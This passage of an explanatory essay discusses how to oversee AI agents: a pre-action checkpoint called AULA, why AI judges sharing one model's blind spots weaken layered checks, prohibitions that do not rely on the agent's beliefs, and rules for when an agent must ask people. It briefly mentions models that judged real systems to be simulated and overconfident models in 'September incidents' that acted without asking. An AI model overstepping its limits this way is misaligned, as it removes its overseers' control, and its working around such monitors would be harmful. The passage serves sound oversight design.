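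The checkpoint in AULA judges each action before the agent takes it, and the agent cannot stop it from referring a case to a person. But to keep up with the agent, the checkpoint needs software to apply standards such as the ban on misleading prices, and if that software is another AI model, it may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose three checks each miss a tenth of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If the same model performs all three checks and makes the same mistakes each time, one in ten gets through. Blycha and colleagues therefore recommend using different models and mechanisms, run by different organisations. This makes shared blind spots less likely, but it doesn't solve the problem of an agent too capable for any available judge to follow.

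They also propose that an AI component could study how the responsible person decides the cases that reach that person and begin to apply the same approach. The component could block an action or ask for further approval, but it could never permit something the contract forbids, which makes its mistakes less dangerous. An error may take useful freedom from the agent, and may even lead the principal to break a promise to a customer, but it cannot give the agent powers that nobody granted.

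Fixed prohibitions also remove some questions from the agent's judgment, though how completely depends on their wording. "Never break into a real company's systems" would not have stopped a model that had decided the systems were simulated, because the model would still have judged whether the prohibition applied. When Anthropic cut off live internet access, the limit worked whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The most reliable prohibitions are those that someone or something other than the agent can apply. But even these leave open everything they don't forbid.

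A duty to ask is more flexible. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its models to check with people who might not endorse a request on reflection, and to seek clarification when needed. If a mistake would be 200 times as bad as the delay from asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.5 per cent. But the agent has to estimate that chance. A model that puts it at 0.1 per cent won't ask, even if the true figure is 10 per cent, and the models in the September incidents seem to have been overconfident in this way.

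The principal can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by deciding in advance when the agent must ask. The council could, for instance, require a question before any release that the system cannot reverse within a day, or before any action the system has never taken. A gauge or a log can show whether such a condition holds. This produces more questions, many unnecessary, and people who receive too many tend to approve them without thinking. Under AULA, too many referrals would narrow the agent's powers or bring in a second approver. Blycha and colleagues concede that their design cannot control how carefully a person considers each referral.

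The council's answer is also more useful on some questions than on others. The system will learn nothing by asking whether a short release would flush out the alga, because the council knows less about algae than it does. But the council had never decided how much stored water it would give up to keep the rest fit to drink. The system can explain what the town would lose under each choice, and the townspeople know better than any river expert which they prefer.
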